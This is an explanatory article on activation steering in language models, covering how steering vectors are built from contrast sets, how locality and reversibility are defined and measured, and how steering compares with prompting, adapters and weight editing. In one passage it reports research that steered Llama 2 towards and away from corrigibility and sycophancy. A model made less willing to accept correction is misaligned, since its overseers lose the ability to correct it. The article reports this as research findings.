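# Locality and reversibility of activation steering in language models, and their limits

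## What is activation steering?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without altering its trained parameters. An operator adds a vector to the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, which shifts the output, for example towards a more cheerful tone or a particular topic. Researchers also call the method activation engineering or representation engineering. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, uses "representation engineering" more broadly to include methods that modify the parameters too.

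### How a language model processes text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next in a sequence, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. Most language models are decoder-only transformers, and steering research mostly describes them in the vocabulary of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

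The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, uses 768 numbers per token; large models can use tens of thousands. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from a token's current vector and adds the result back in. The running total is called the token's residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, the model converts the total into next-token probabilities.

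Each layer has two parts, attention and a small neural network that processes each token separately. Only attention lets tokens influence one another. It computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's residual stream. It then compares each token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, converts the similarities into proportions that sum to one, and returns the average of the corresponding values, weighted by those proportions. This copies information between the tokens' residual streams, but only from earlier tokens to later ones.

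Later text cannot alter the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the model keeps them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two phases. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and stores keys and values for every layer. In the decode phase, it processes one new token at a time, appends that token's key and value, and computes attention over everything in the cache.

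The model's weights include the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and the numbers inside the small networks. Training sets the weights, and the model then uses the same ones for every user's text. They are also common to all tokens, as *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (2026) notes. An activation is a vector that the model computes with those weights for one token at one layer, so it changes with the text. Like the weights, the key-value cache persists from one token to the next, but the model derives it from activations, and it grows with each token and lasts only as long as the conversation.

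### One steered forward pass

A forward pass is one run through the stack of layers. Suppose that an operator already has a steering vector v, typically the difference between the model's activations on texts that show a behaviour and on texts that do not. The model processes the prompt as usual up to layer ℓ, where the residual stream of some token holds the activation h. A few lines of extra code replace h with

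h + αv

and the remaining layers run on the result. The number α is the steering strength, and zero means no intervention. Later layers handle the sum as they would any other activation: they compute queries, keys and values from it and add their own results on top, and the model arrives at different next-token probabilities. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the residual stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it, which helps to explain how one addition partway up can carry through to the output.

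In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed a vector from the prompts "Love" and "Hate" and added it to a model's activations while the model processed the words "I hate you because". The model then continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" instead of the insult it produced without the vector. The researchers compare the vector to a "virtual bias term". A bias is a constant that part of a network adds to its result regardless of the input, and steering supplies such a constant from outside.

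A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Let h = (10, 5) and v = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. With α = 5, the new activation h + αv is (10 + 3, 5 + 4) = (13, 9). The amount of the activation along v (the dot product of the two vectors) rises from 10 to 15. With α = −5, the new activation is (7, 1), and the amount along v drops to 5. In both cases, the part of the activation at right angles to v stays the same.

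### Layer, position, strength and sign

To apply the formula, the operator must choose four things, the first of which is the layer. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, searched for vectors that would make the 12-layer GPT-2 reproduce a given sentence, and scored the match from 0 to 100. Vectors added at layer 6 or 7 scored above 99, compared with 34 at the token embedding, before the first layer, and 7 just before the output. The best layer can also be much earlier. When Turner and colleagues steered the larger GPT-2-XL towards the topic of weddings, the effect peaked at layer 6 of 48, where more than 90% of completions mentioned weddings, against about 2% without steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes injection at roughly two-thirds of the model's depth. In practice, operators try a range of layers and keep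 whichever works.

Methods vary just as much in which tokens they steer. *Steering Awareness* steers only the final token of the prompt. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) can steer either all tokens, including the prompt, or only generated tokens. Steering a single token can be enough. In Subramani and colleagues' experiment on sentences of up to 128 tokens, adding the vector at layer 6 for only the first token scored 99.8, against 100 for adding it at every token. The vector was not added to later tokens, but they could attend to keys and values computed from the steered token.

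Steering strength α is hard to interpret on its own because the length of activations differs between layers and between models. If h has length 50 at one layer and 500 at another, an added vector of length 10 is a fifth of the first length and a fiftieth of the second. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore measures α as a fraction of the activation's length. The formula becomes h + α‖h‖v̂, where ‖h‖ is the length of h and v̂ is v rescaled to length 1, and the experiments try every α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. *Steering Awareness* doesn't rescale the vectors it computes from its data. An α of 4 may therefore be a much weaker intervention in one paper than in another.

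The output also doesn't change smoothly with α. Subramani and colleagues steered the review sentence "the taste is excellent!" towards negative sentiment. At strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, the model reproduced the sentence unchanged. At 1.5 it produced "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter", and at 2.0 it produced "the taste is unpleasant."

The same vector can increase or decrease a behaviour, depending on the sign of α. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) cites work that used residual-stream interventions both to increase and to decrease sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

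### Removing a direction

The second common operation deletes a direction instead of pushing along it. Let d be a vector of length 1. The operator replaces h with

h − d(dᵀh)

where dᵀh is the dot product, a single number that gives the amount of h along d. With d = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (10, 5) again, dᵀh is 10. Subtracting 10d = (6, 8) leaves (4, −3), which has nothing along d and is otherwise intact. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) presents this operation, under the name directional ablation, beside activation addition as the two popular ways of applying a steering vector.

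Addition moves every activation by the same amount, while the change from projection depends on the activation's amount along d. For example, a second activation, (5, 0), has an amount of 3 along d. Adding 5d moves it by (3, 4), the same as the first. Projection removes 3 units from it, compared with 10 from the first, and would leave an activation with nothing along d unchanged. This plain form of projection also has no strength to tune, since it always reduces the amount along d to zero.

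The component does not necessarily stay at zero, because the next layer may write it back. The usual remedy is to project the direction out at every layer, which intervenes in far more of the network than adding a vector at one layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took a direction found at layer 40 of an 80-layer model and projected it out at all 80 layers. Most of the behaviour under study disappeared, though it survived in 9 completions in one half of the test and 5 in the other. Removing a random direction in the same way, as a control, left the behaviour in place but still changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions in one half and 44 of 50 in the other.

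### Other ways to change a model's behaviour

Prompting changes only the input text. It needs no training and no access to the model's internals, but the control is indirect, and Ostermann and colleagues note that results depend on phrasing and on the order of examples. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrite texts at one of three reading levels. With prompting alone, the output matched the requested level 37% of the time, barely better than chance. They used the base model, which isn't trained to follow instructions, so the figure probably understates how well prompting works with the models most people use.

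Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples and, in its full form, adjusts all the weights. The new weights then affect how the model processes every input, including those unrelated to the new examples, and the model may lose abilities it had before. Fine-tuning is mathematically related to steering because changing the weights also shifts activations. If part of a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, the output shifts by ΔW·x. This shift varies with x, whereas a steering vector is the same each time. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) builds on this kind of correspondence and trains activation interventions that come within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning with 0.04% as many trained parameters. The correspondence is a first-order approximation and may not hold for large changes.

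Low-rank adapters, usually called LoRA, make fine-tuning more efficient by freezing the original weights and training only a correction ΔW, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 correction needs only 65,536. The operator can store the correction separately from the model, but making one still takes a training run.

Weight editing, which Turner and colleagues class as targeted fine-tuning, alters selected weights to change something specific, often a single fact that the model reproduces. Like fine-tuning, it has known side effects on overall performance. Weight editing and steering can overlap. According to the beginner's guide *Implementing activation steering*, an operator can also steer by changing a bias parameter, provided that the chosen part of the network has a suitable structure. The forward pass then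 performs the same addition, but the vector is stored as part of the model's weights.

### From sentence vectors to behaviour vectors

Before researchers steered language models, those working on image generators knew that moving along a fixed direction in a model's internal space could change, for example, the expression on a generated face. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues applied a related idea to text, using a classifier to adjust a language model's activations as it generated text. Subramani and colleagues introduced "steering vectors" in 2022. Each vector represented one sentence and was laborious to find. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until the frozen model produced that sentence. They also averaged the vectors for 100 positive reviews and those for 100 negative reviews, and found that the difference between the two averages could flip the sentiment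 of a new sentence.

In 2023 Turner and colleagues obtained a usable vector without the optimisation, by subtracting the activations of two prompts. Li and colleagues independently developed Inference-Time Intervention, which steers selected attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) towards truthful answers. Zou and colleagues then introduced a broader set of techniques called representation engineering. In 2024 Rimsky and colleagues published Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages the differences over many examples to get a more stable direction. Arditi and colleagues published their work on directional ablation the same year. By then, researchers had also extracted vectors for whole tasks that a model picks up from examples in its prompt, according to the literature review in *REVEAL* (2026).

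### Why leave the weights alone?

One reason to use steering is that it takes few resources. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) observes that steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning and adds little computation when the model runs. Turner and colleagues' method works from a single pair of prompts and produces one list of numbers, which is short compared with the model's billions of weights.

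Steering is also flexible. Wehner and colleagues stress that an operator can switch it on or off, or adjust its strength, for each request. One copy of the weights can then serve users who want different behaviour, and operators can try a stronger setting by changing α instead of retraining. They can also combine steering with prompting. Researchers can use steering to test their interpretation of a model. If adding a direction produces the behaviour they thought it represented, that is causal evidence for their interpretation.

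Activation steering requires access to a model's activations, so people who can reach the model only through a text interface can't use it. An and colleagues add that users must choose the layer again for each architecture. Ostermann and colleagues still see a distinct role for steering when a change should be temporary or conditional and the original model should stay intact. They describe the change as local and reversible.

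## What does it mean for a behavioural change to be local and reversible?

A change to a language model can be local in where it acts, which inputs it affects or which behaviours it alters, and it can be local in any one of these ways without the others. Ostermann and colleagues use "local" mainly to mean that steering acts at chosen points inside a running model. They call the absence of effects on unrelated behaviour "specificity".

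### Site, input and behaviour

Locality of site means the intervention acts directly on only a few layers, token positions or directions. An operator can confirm this by reading the code. If the code adds a vector only at layer 16, the site is local, even though every later layer computes with the altered activation.

Locality of input means that the output changes only on inputs where the operator wants a change. Suppose a company wants formal replies to complaints and its usual style everywhere else. Adding a vector on every message makes all the replies formal, so the change isn't local in this sense, even if only formality changes. A gate, which is a rule for whether to apply the vector to each input or token, can restrict the change to complaints. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes steering only when necessary as underexplored and challenging.

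A behavioural change is local if the target behaviour changes and other behaviours and abilities do not. Establishing this requires measuring the behaviours that the intervention was supposed to leave alone, because reading the code can't show whether they changed.

Steering a model at a local site can change many behaviours besides the one targeted. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, by adding a single direction at layer 16 of 34. The direction for "initiative" significantly shifted 36 of the 66 other behaviours they scored. They added the vector at every token, so the intervention was local in layers and directions, but not in positions.

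Few interventions leave everything else exactly as it was, so a usable definition needs a tolerance. Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, sort a model's evaluations into the target, those that must hold up, and those whose decline doesn't matter for the intended use. For each evaluation φ that must hold up, they require

E[Y_φ(steered model) − Y_φ(original model)] ≥ −ε_φ

where Y_φ is the score, E is the average over runs and ε_φ is the largest acceptable drop. Whether a vector counts as local therefore depends on the use. If a vector shortens answers and also weakens arithmetic, it may be fine for writing headlines and useless for tutoring. The condition is also one-sided. It suits abilities, where only a drop is bad, but for a trait such as assertiveness an unrequested rise is a side effect too, and the operator would need to limit changes in both directions.

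### Locality in model editing

Researchers who edit facts in language models had already defined locality. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced MEND, which trains small auxiliary networks to turn one corrected answer into an update of the model's weights. Building on work by Sinitsin and colleagues and by De Cao and colleagues, they wanted edits to be reliable, general and local. If an edit changes the model's answer about who is British prime minister from Theresa May to Boris Johnson, the model should give the new answer (reliability), give it also when asked "Who is the UK PM?" (generality), and still name the same team when asked who Messi plays for (locality).

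One of their own edits failed this test. After they edited the model to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico, it also named him as vice president. Its previous answer for vice president was also wrong, so a test that only marks answers right or wrong would have shown no change.

Mitchell and colleagues defined an edit as local if the model's output probabilities on unrelated inputs stay close to those of the original. In their results, however, they reported "drawdown", the loss of accuracy or rise in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) after an edit. Drawdown measures the drop in performance rather than the change in output probabilities. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) also defines locality as agreement between the edited and unedited models on inputs outside the scope of the edit. It adds that nobody can check all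 such inputs, so researchers pick a set in advance.

Whether a change appears local can depend on which inputs are used to test it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, a method that stores a new fact by changing one matrix in one layer. The researchers first measured specificity as accuracy on an unrelated question from a large pool. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% correctly before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after editing by any of seven methods. They concluded that this score was not a sensitive measure of damage, because an edit is most likely to affect closely related subjects.

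They therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts with "neighbourhood prompts" about similar subjects. If an edit changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the prompts ask about other physicists. The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts on which the model still gives the original answer a higher probability than the new one. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, which had looked harmless on the random questions, cut the score from 78.1% to 40.4% in GPT-2 XL and from 83.0% to 10.3% in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. ROME also edits a single layer, but GPT-J still scored 78.9% after ROME edits. Both methods edited about equally small parts of the model, so the size of the edited part can't explain the difference. Mitchell and colleagues report a similar observation by De Cao and colleagues, that limiting how much the weights change does not always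 limit how much the outputs change.

These tests compare the edited model with the original, including the original's mistakes. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL generated text describing the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer. After MEND changed Curie's field to medicine, the generated text placed Millikan in medicine too. After ROME made the same edit, the text still described him as an astronomer, and the researchers counted that as a success for specificity.

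Later papers apply the same idea in different ways. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies it to moral judgements, which are closer to what steering usually targets. An edit might change the model's verdict on neglecting one's duties from "irresponsibility" to "autonomy", and the test checks whether the model still gives its original verdict on ten similar scenarios. *KLOD* (2026) scores locality as the share of tokens on which the edited and original models make the same prediction. It measures general ability separately, using tests including mathematics, knowledge and translation.

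Prompts can also miss a side effect because nothing in them triggers it. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to make a small GPT-2 place the Louvre in Rome. Once the text mentioned the Louvre, the model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Standard neighbourhood prompts leave out the edited subject, so the researchers added a statement of the edit before each one. For GPT-J edited with ROME, this lowered the neighbourhood score from 79% to 33%. The unedited model's score also fell, from 83% to 63%, so the edit accounts for only part of the drop.

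### Measuring the change in probabilities

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also objected that the neighbourhood score compares the probabilities of only two answers. An edit that makes "Rome" more likely may also make "Vatican" more likely, and the score would not reflect that. They proposed using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Mitchell and colleagues had used in their definition, to compare the whole next-token distribution before and after the edit.

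The same measure works for steering. Take N prompts that have nothing to do with the target behaviour. For prompt i, let pᵢ(w) be the probability that the unsteered model gives to token w as the next token, and let qᵢ(w) be the probability with steering. The average divergence is

D = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_w pᵢ(w) ln(pᵢ(w) / qᵢ(w))

The inner sum is zero if steering leaves the distribution unchanged, and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. Each token's term is weighted by pᵢ(w), so the measure responds most to changes in the probabilities of tokens to which the original model assigned high probability.

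Suppose that only two tokens are possible after some prompt. The unsteered model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the steered model 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037 nats

The first token is still the most likely, so a benchmark that scores only the model's top answer gives the same result in both cases. If the same is true of every question, accuracy doesn't change. Users may still notice a difference, because chat systems commonly pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, and the second token now appears twice as often. In a reply with ten independent choices of this kind, the chance of getting the first token every time would drop from 35% to 11%.

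Accuracy can also stay the same when top answers do change. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right may get five of those wrong under steering and five others right. It may also replace one wrong answer with another, as in the vice president of Mexico example. A multiple-choice test does not measure whether the model has become ruder or more long-winded.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, measured how large the gap can get. They made 2,000 factual edits at once to Llama 3 8B and varied the strength of a penalty that protects other knowledge. The table gives their results on two standard datasets with the weakest penalty. "Same top token" is the share of unrelated questions for which the edited and original models had the same most likely next token.

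| Dataset | Accuracy-type score before edits | After edits | KL divergence | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (multiple edits) | 89.3% | 87.1% | 0.552 | 74.1% |
| zsRE | 38.5% | 42.9% | 1.032 | 29.4% |

After weight edits, the model's first choice of token changed for about 70% of the zsRE questions, while the accuracy score went up. The reference answers partly explain this. When Liu and colleagues had another model compare Llama's original answers with those in the dataset, only about a third matched. On the remaining questions, there was little correct knowledge for an edit to damage. A steering vector may shift probabilities by much less, but anyone who tests steering with reference answers alone has the same problem.

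KL divergence measures how much the output changed, but not whether the change matters. If steering swaps the probabilities of two tokens at 0.51 and 0.49, the top answer flips, yet the divergence is only about 0.0008 nats, far below the 0.037 in the example above. A harmless preference for "big" over "large" might score higher. Averaging also hides large changes concentrated in a few prompts. If 99 prompts are untouched and one has a divergence of 3.7, the average is again 0.037. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their version covers only the first token after the question, so it can miss changes later in the answer.

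Side effects are usually harder to isolate in steering than in factual edits. A question about Messi is clearly outside the scope of an edit about the prime minister, but a vector for cheerfulness is supposed to change the wording of a recipe, a weather report and a reply about Messi. The divergence on those prompts therefore includes both the intended change and any side effects. To separate them, researchers have to use prompts on which the target behaviour shouldn't appear, or score other behaviours directly, as Ong and colleagues did.

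### What has to be restored?

Ostermann and colleagues define reversibility as the extent to which someone can undo or adjust an adaptation without lasting side effects on the model. They note that researchers rarely test it because it often seems obvious that fine-tuning is hard to reverse and methods that leave the model's weights unchanged are easy to reverse. This definition covers only the model, but an operator who steers a live system may need to restore other things too.

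If an operator steers an assistant towards brevity for the first ten messages of a conversation and then sets α to zero, the model itself returns to normal immediately. We know without an experiment that a new conversation will run exactly as it would have without the vector, because h + 0·v = h and the weights never changed.

Turning off steering does not fully restore the running conversation. Its text still contains ten terse replies, and its key-value cache still holds keys and values that the model computed from steered activations. Later tokens attend to both, so the eleventh reply may differ from what an unsteered assistant would have written. To restore the conversation fully, the operator has to delete the steered replies and recompute the cache from the first steered token.

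Changing α or the cache does not undo what the replies have already caused. For example, a user may have acted on a terse answer that left out a warning, or a steered agent may have sent an email or overwritten a file.

### Undoing the arithmetic

A change is also reversible, in a second sense, if an operator can recover the original activation from the altered one. Addition meets this condition when the operator knows α and v, because if h′ = h + αv, then h = h′ − αv. In the earlier example, steering added 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to (10, 5), giving (13, 9). Subtracting (3, 4) gives (10, 5) again, apart from rounding error.

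Subtracting αv undoes the steering only at the site where it was added. Later layers compute on the steered activation, and they usually do more than pass αv along unchanged. For example, a toy layer that adds the square of its input to the running total turns an activation of 2 into 2 + 4 = 6. If steering first adds 1, the layer produces 3 + 9 = 12, and subtracting 1 afterwards gives 11 instead of 6. To recover the 6, the operator has to remove the vector at the original site and rerun the later layers.

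Projection discards information even at the site where it is applied. In the earlier example, projecting d = (0.6, 0.8) out of (10, 5) left (4, −3). Projecting d out of (7, 1), or any other activation that differs from these only along d, gives the same result, so the original activation cannot be recovered from the result alone. An operator who saved the deleted amount, one number per token at each layer, could add it back: (4, −3) + 10d = (10, 5).

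Projection can still be undone, because it leaves the weights intact and processing the same text without it produces the original activations. An intervention that alters stored parameters can also be easy to undo. *Why Steering Works* (2026) also notes that a fixed steering vector can be stored in a layer's bias. An operator who adds it there can subtract it later. In practice, reversibility depends on whether the operator has kept the information needed to undo the change.

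### Steering beside prompts, adapters and new weights

Several other methods are also reversible by that standard. The table below compares steering to prompting, to adapters that stay separate from the model (such as LoRA), and to changes that overwrite the weights.

| Method | Site | Inputs affected | Other behaviours | To restore the model | To restore a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
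| Steering vector | Often one layer or a few | All, unless a gate restricts it | Depend on the vector and its strength | Set α to zero | Delete steered replies and recompute from the first steered token |
| Prompt | Input text only | Conversations that contain the prompt | Can shift with small changes in wording | Nothing to restore | Delete the prompt and the replies that followed, then recompute |
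| Detachable adapter | Selected matrices, often in many layers | All, while the adapter is attached | Depend on the training | Detach the adapter | Delete replies made with the adapter and recompute |
| Overwritten weights | From one matrix to the whole model | Potentially all | Full fine-tuning can erase abilities; factual edits can spread to related facts | Reload a saved copy or subtract a saved change | Restore the weights first, then delete replies and recompute |

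Ostermann and colleagues rate prompts, adapters, LoRA and steering as reversible, and only full fine-tuning (including training from human feedback) as irreversible. So being able to remove a steering vector doesn't distinguish steering from prompting or from a detachable adapter.

They do separate the methods on specificity, rating steering positive, prompts and adapters mixed, and full fine-tuning negative. They call these ratings indicative rather than definitive. Part of the evidence for steering is that it lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by only 2% to 4%. But the zsRE results above show that a model's output can change a lot while its accuracy stays steady. Measured comparisons of steering with prompting and fine-tuning are a better guide than these ratings.

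Steering has a clearer advantage over adapters in storage. Cui and Chen report that for a model with 7 billion parameters, a steering vector takes less than 10 kB, while an adapter made with QLoRA, a memory-saving version of LoRA, takes around 50 MB. They point out that users can therefore keep many vectors at hand. The vector figure is consistent with storing 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, which takes about 8 kB. A backup of all the weights at the same precision would need about 14 GB. Prompts are as convenient to store as vectors, since a 300-word instruction takes about 2 kB.

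## How does a contrast set produce a steering vector, and what does the vector contain?

A contrast set pairs examples of a behaviour with examples of its absence or its opposite. The steering vector is the difference of means, which is the average activation on one side minus the average on the other. It contains whatever differs between the two sides on average, which may include more than the target behaviour.

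### The procedure

Joschka Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* illustrates the procedure with a dataset about short-sighted choices. One question offers the model 100 dollars after a week (A) or 10 dollars now (B). The operator makes two copies of the question and appends the short-sighted answer, B, to one and A to the other. The model processes both copies, and the operator records the activation at each answer letter after one chosen layer. Subtracting the activation for A from that for B gives one activation difference.

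The operator repeats this for a few hundred questions and averages the differences:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

N is the number of questions, hᵢ⁺ is the activation for question i with the answer that matches the behaviour, and hᵢ⁻ is the activation with the other answer. Averaging each set of activations first and then subtracting gives the same v. The operator supplies both answers to each question, and the model processes them without choosing between them.

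The operator tries many combinations of layer and steering strength on questions left out of the contrast set and keeps the one with the largest effect. With dozens of layers and several strengths to try, one combination may do well by luck, so a fair measurement needs a third set of questions. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) split the data this way. For sycophancy, Raj used 900 examples to build the vector, 300 to choose the setting and 300 for the final test. Raj then measured how far steering moved the average probability of the behaviour's answer in the intended direction. Over 109 settings across four models, this gain averaged 0.125 on the questions used for choosing and 0.124 on the final test, so luck contributed almost nothing.

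### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

In 2023, Turner and colleagues used the smallest possible contrast set, a single pair of short prompts. Their method, Activation Addition, pads the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, then subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's at each position. The operator adds the result at a chosen position in the user's prompt.

One experiment tested whether the effect of steering stayed on topic, using a vector computed from the prompt "weddings" and a blank prompt. It compared GPT-2-XL's perplexity with and without steering on 300,000 sampled web documents, half of which contained words such as "bride" or "honeymoon". The steered model predicted wedding-related text better and unrelated text about as well as before. In a sample of 500 documents, the tokens whose probability rose most were mainly about weddings, while those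 whose probability fell most had no obvious theme and changed less.

Turner and colleagues concluded that the method preserves performance on tasks other than the target. They also tested general knowledge with 29,774 fill-in sentences and reported that the model kept it. In their tests on toxic language, however, steering had side effects. It lowered the toxicity score of Meta's 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model from 0.134 to 0.112, but the text also became less fluent (a disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8) and less relevant to the prompt. With Llama 3, disfluency rose much less, from 6.3 to 6.7, but toxicity also fell much less, from 0.114 to 0.108.

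The two members of a pair can differ in many accidental ways. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in how often people use them and which words usually follow them. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs, using the procedure described above. Later papers often cite this work under the name Rimsky, which Panickssery used in the 2024 conference version.

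They steered two chat models, Llama 2 7B and 13B, on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination, short-sighted choices and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction by the people in charge). They tested every layer on 50 questions not used to build the vectors, and found the largest effects at or near layer 13 in the smaller model and layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. They added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. In the 13B model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, although it was meant to raise it.

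Panickssery and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate free-form answers from 1 to 10 for the target behaviour. Large steering strengths made the text visibly worse, so they limited the range of strengths. To test the steered model's ability, they took ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, rewrote them with two answer options, and recorded the average probability that the model gave to the correct one. They found no significant effect. However, the test is narrow because it has only 570 questions and guessing scores 0.5.

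### What subtraction removes

Panickssery and colleagues argue that keeping the question the same and changing only the answer isolates the behaviour, because everything else cancels. The cancellation is easiest to see with simple arithmetic. Suppose that an activation had only three numbers, for the target trait, the length of the reply and the topic. On examples with the trait, the average activation is (2, 1.5, 5). On examples without it, the average is (0, 0.5, 5). The steering vector is

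(2, 1.5, 5) − (0, 0.5, 5) = (2, 1, 0)

Both sides of the contrast set have the same topic, so the topic cancels out of the steering vector. This helps make steering local, because adding the vector to a conversation about something else doesn't add the topic of the examples. But the examples with the trait were also longer on average, and that difference remains in the vector. Length is a confound, a second property that varies together with the one under study. If the coordinates represent trait, length and topic, adding the vector (2, 1, 0) to a new activation of (0, 1, 3) gives (2, 2, 3), so the reply gains the trait and also gets longer.

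The operator can fix this by matching the pairs for length. If both sides average 1 on the length axis, the subtraction is (2, 1, 5) − (0, 1, 5) = (2, 0, 0), and steering no longer changes the length. Not every pair has to match. If the positive example is longer in one pair and the negative example is longer by the same amount in another, the differences cancel in the average.

Contrastive Activation Addition relies on averaging to cancel out the answer letters. In the question about dollars, the two copies differ in both the short-sighted choice and the letter, so the activation difference includes "B minus A". If the short-sighted answer is B in half of the questions and A in the other half, the letters cancel across the dataset. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate their activations by letter. Separation by behaviour appeared only about a third of the way through the layers,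 and for one dataset it appeared abruptly between layers 9 and 10. A vector computed at layer 5 from unbalanced pairs might therefore contain little except the letter.

Adding more examples reduces the effect of accidental differences but not of systematic ones. Braun used cosine similarity to compare vectors from small random subsets with a vector from 500 pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For most of the 36 datasets, 100 pairs were enough for a similarity above 0.9, and 150 were enough for 0.95. But if the positive examples are longer in every pair, even 10,000 pairs will give the same (2, 1, 0), only more precisely.

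Real activations don't have labelled axes, so the operator can't read off a number for length. A language model may also represent the trait differently in long and short replies, in which case matching the averages removes only part of the confound. Some confounds are also part of the behaviour itself. For example, a vector for thoroughness that didn't change the length of replies might not be very useful.

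### Subtracting the wrong thing

Since subtraction removes whatever the two sides share, a badly chosen comparison can also remove the behaviour. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, tested this directly. The aim was to store something a user had said, such as "I can't stand jazz music", as a vector that could influence a later conversation. To make the vector, Jumle ran a follow-up message ("I want to discover some new music") after the user's statement and again after some reference text or none, and took a weighted average of the activation differences over the follow-up's tokens. Only the reference varied. It was one of three things:

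- the opposite statement, "I'm a huge jazz fan"
- the average of eight alternatives with the same wording, such as "I can't stand rock music"
- nothing, so that the model processed the follow-up on its own

The same arithmetic as before gives the likely results. If one axis represents attitude (−1 for dislike, +1 for liking) and another represents jazz, then "I can't stand jazz" is (−1, 1), "I'm a huge jazz fan" is (1, 1) and "I can't stand rock" is (−1, 0). Subtracting the opposite statement (the jazz fan's) from the first leaves (−2, 0), which is only dislike. Subtracting the alternative (the one about rock) instead cancels the dislike and leaves (0, 1), which is only jazz.

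Jumle tested the vectors on Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B, two open models from Alibaba, with eight dislikes (seven for the smaller model). The models answered open-ended questions such as what to listen to while cooking. Another language model scored each coherent reply +1 if its recommendations suited the user, −1 if they went against the user's preference, and 0 otherwise. Incoherent replies also scored 0. The table shows how much the average score changed compared with no stored vector. For example, the average rises by 0.25 if 25 of 100 replies go from 0 to +1 and the rest stay the same.

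| Subtracted | Left over in the two-axis example | Change, 2B model | Change, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite statement | (−2, 0) | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| Average of eight alternatives | (0, 1) | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| Nothing | (−1, 1) | −0.25 | −0.31 |

Only subtracting the opposite made the replies avoid what the user disliked. When the alternatives were subtracted, the stored dislike acted as a liking for every item on both models. For example, when asked for music to cook to, the 9B model suggested "Jazz Classics: Miles Davis, Bill Evans, or Chet Baker". Subtracting nothing left both the attitude and the topic in the vector, and the topic had the stronger effect. Jumle attributes this to language models representing negation only weakly.

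Reading the vectors through the model's output layer supports this account. Subtracting the opposite gave a vector that favoured words for things the user would like over words for the disliked thing, by 3.7 points on the smaller model and 4.2 on the larger. Subtracting alternatives gave a vector that favoured the disliked thing, by 10.6 and 11.6 points. For preferences the user had stated positively, all three references gave vectors that pointed the same way. This may be why subtracting a blank prompt from "weddings" worked for Turner and colleagues, who wanted to add the topic itself.

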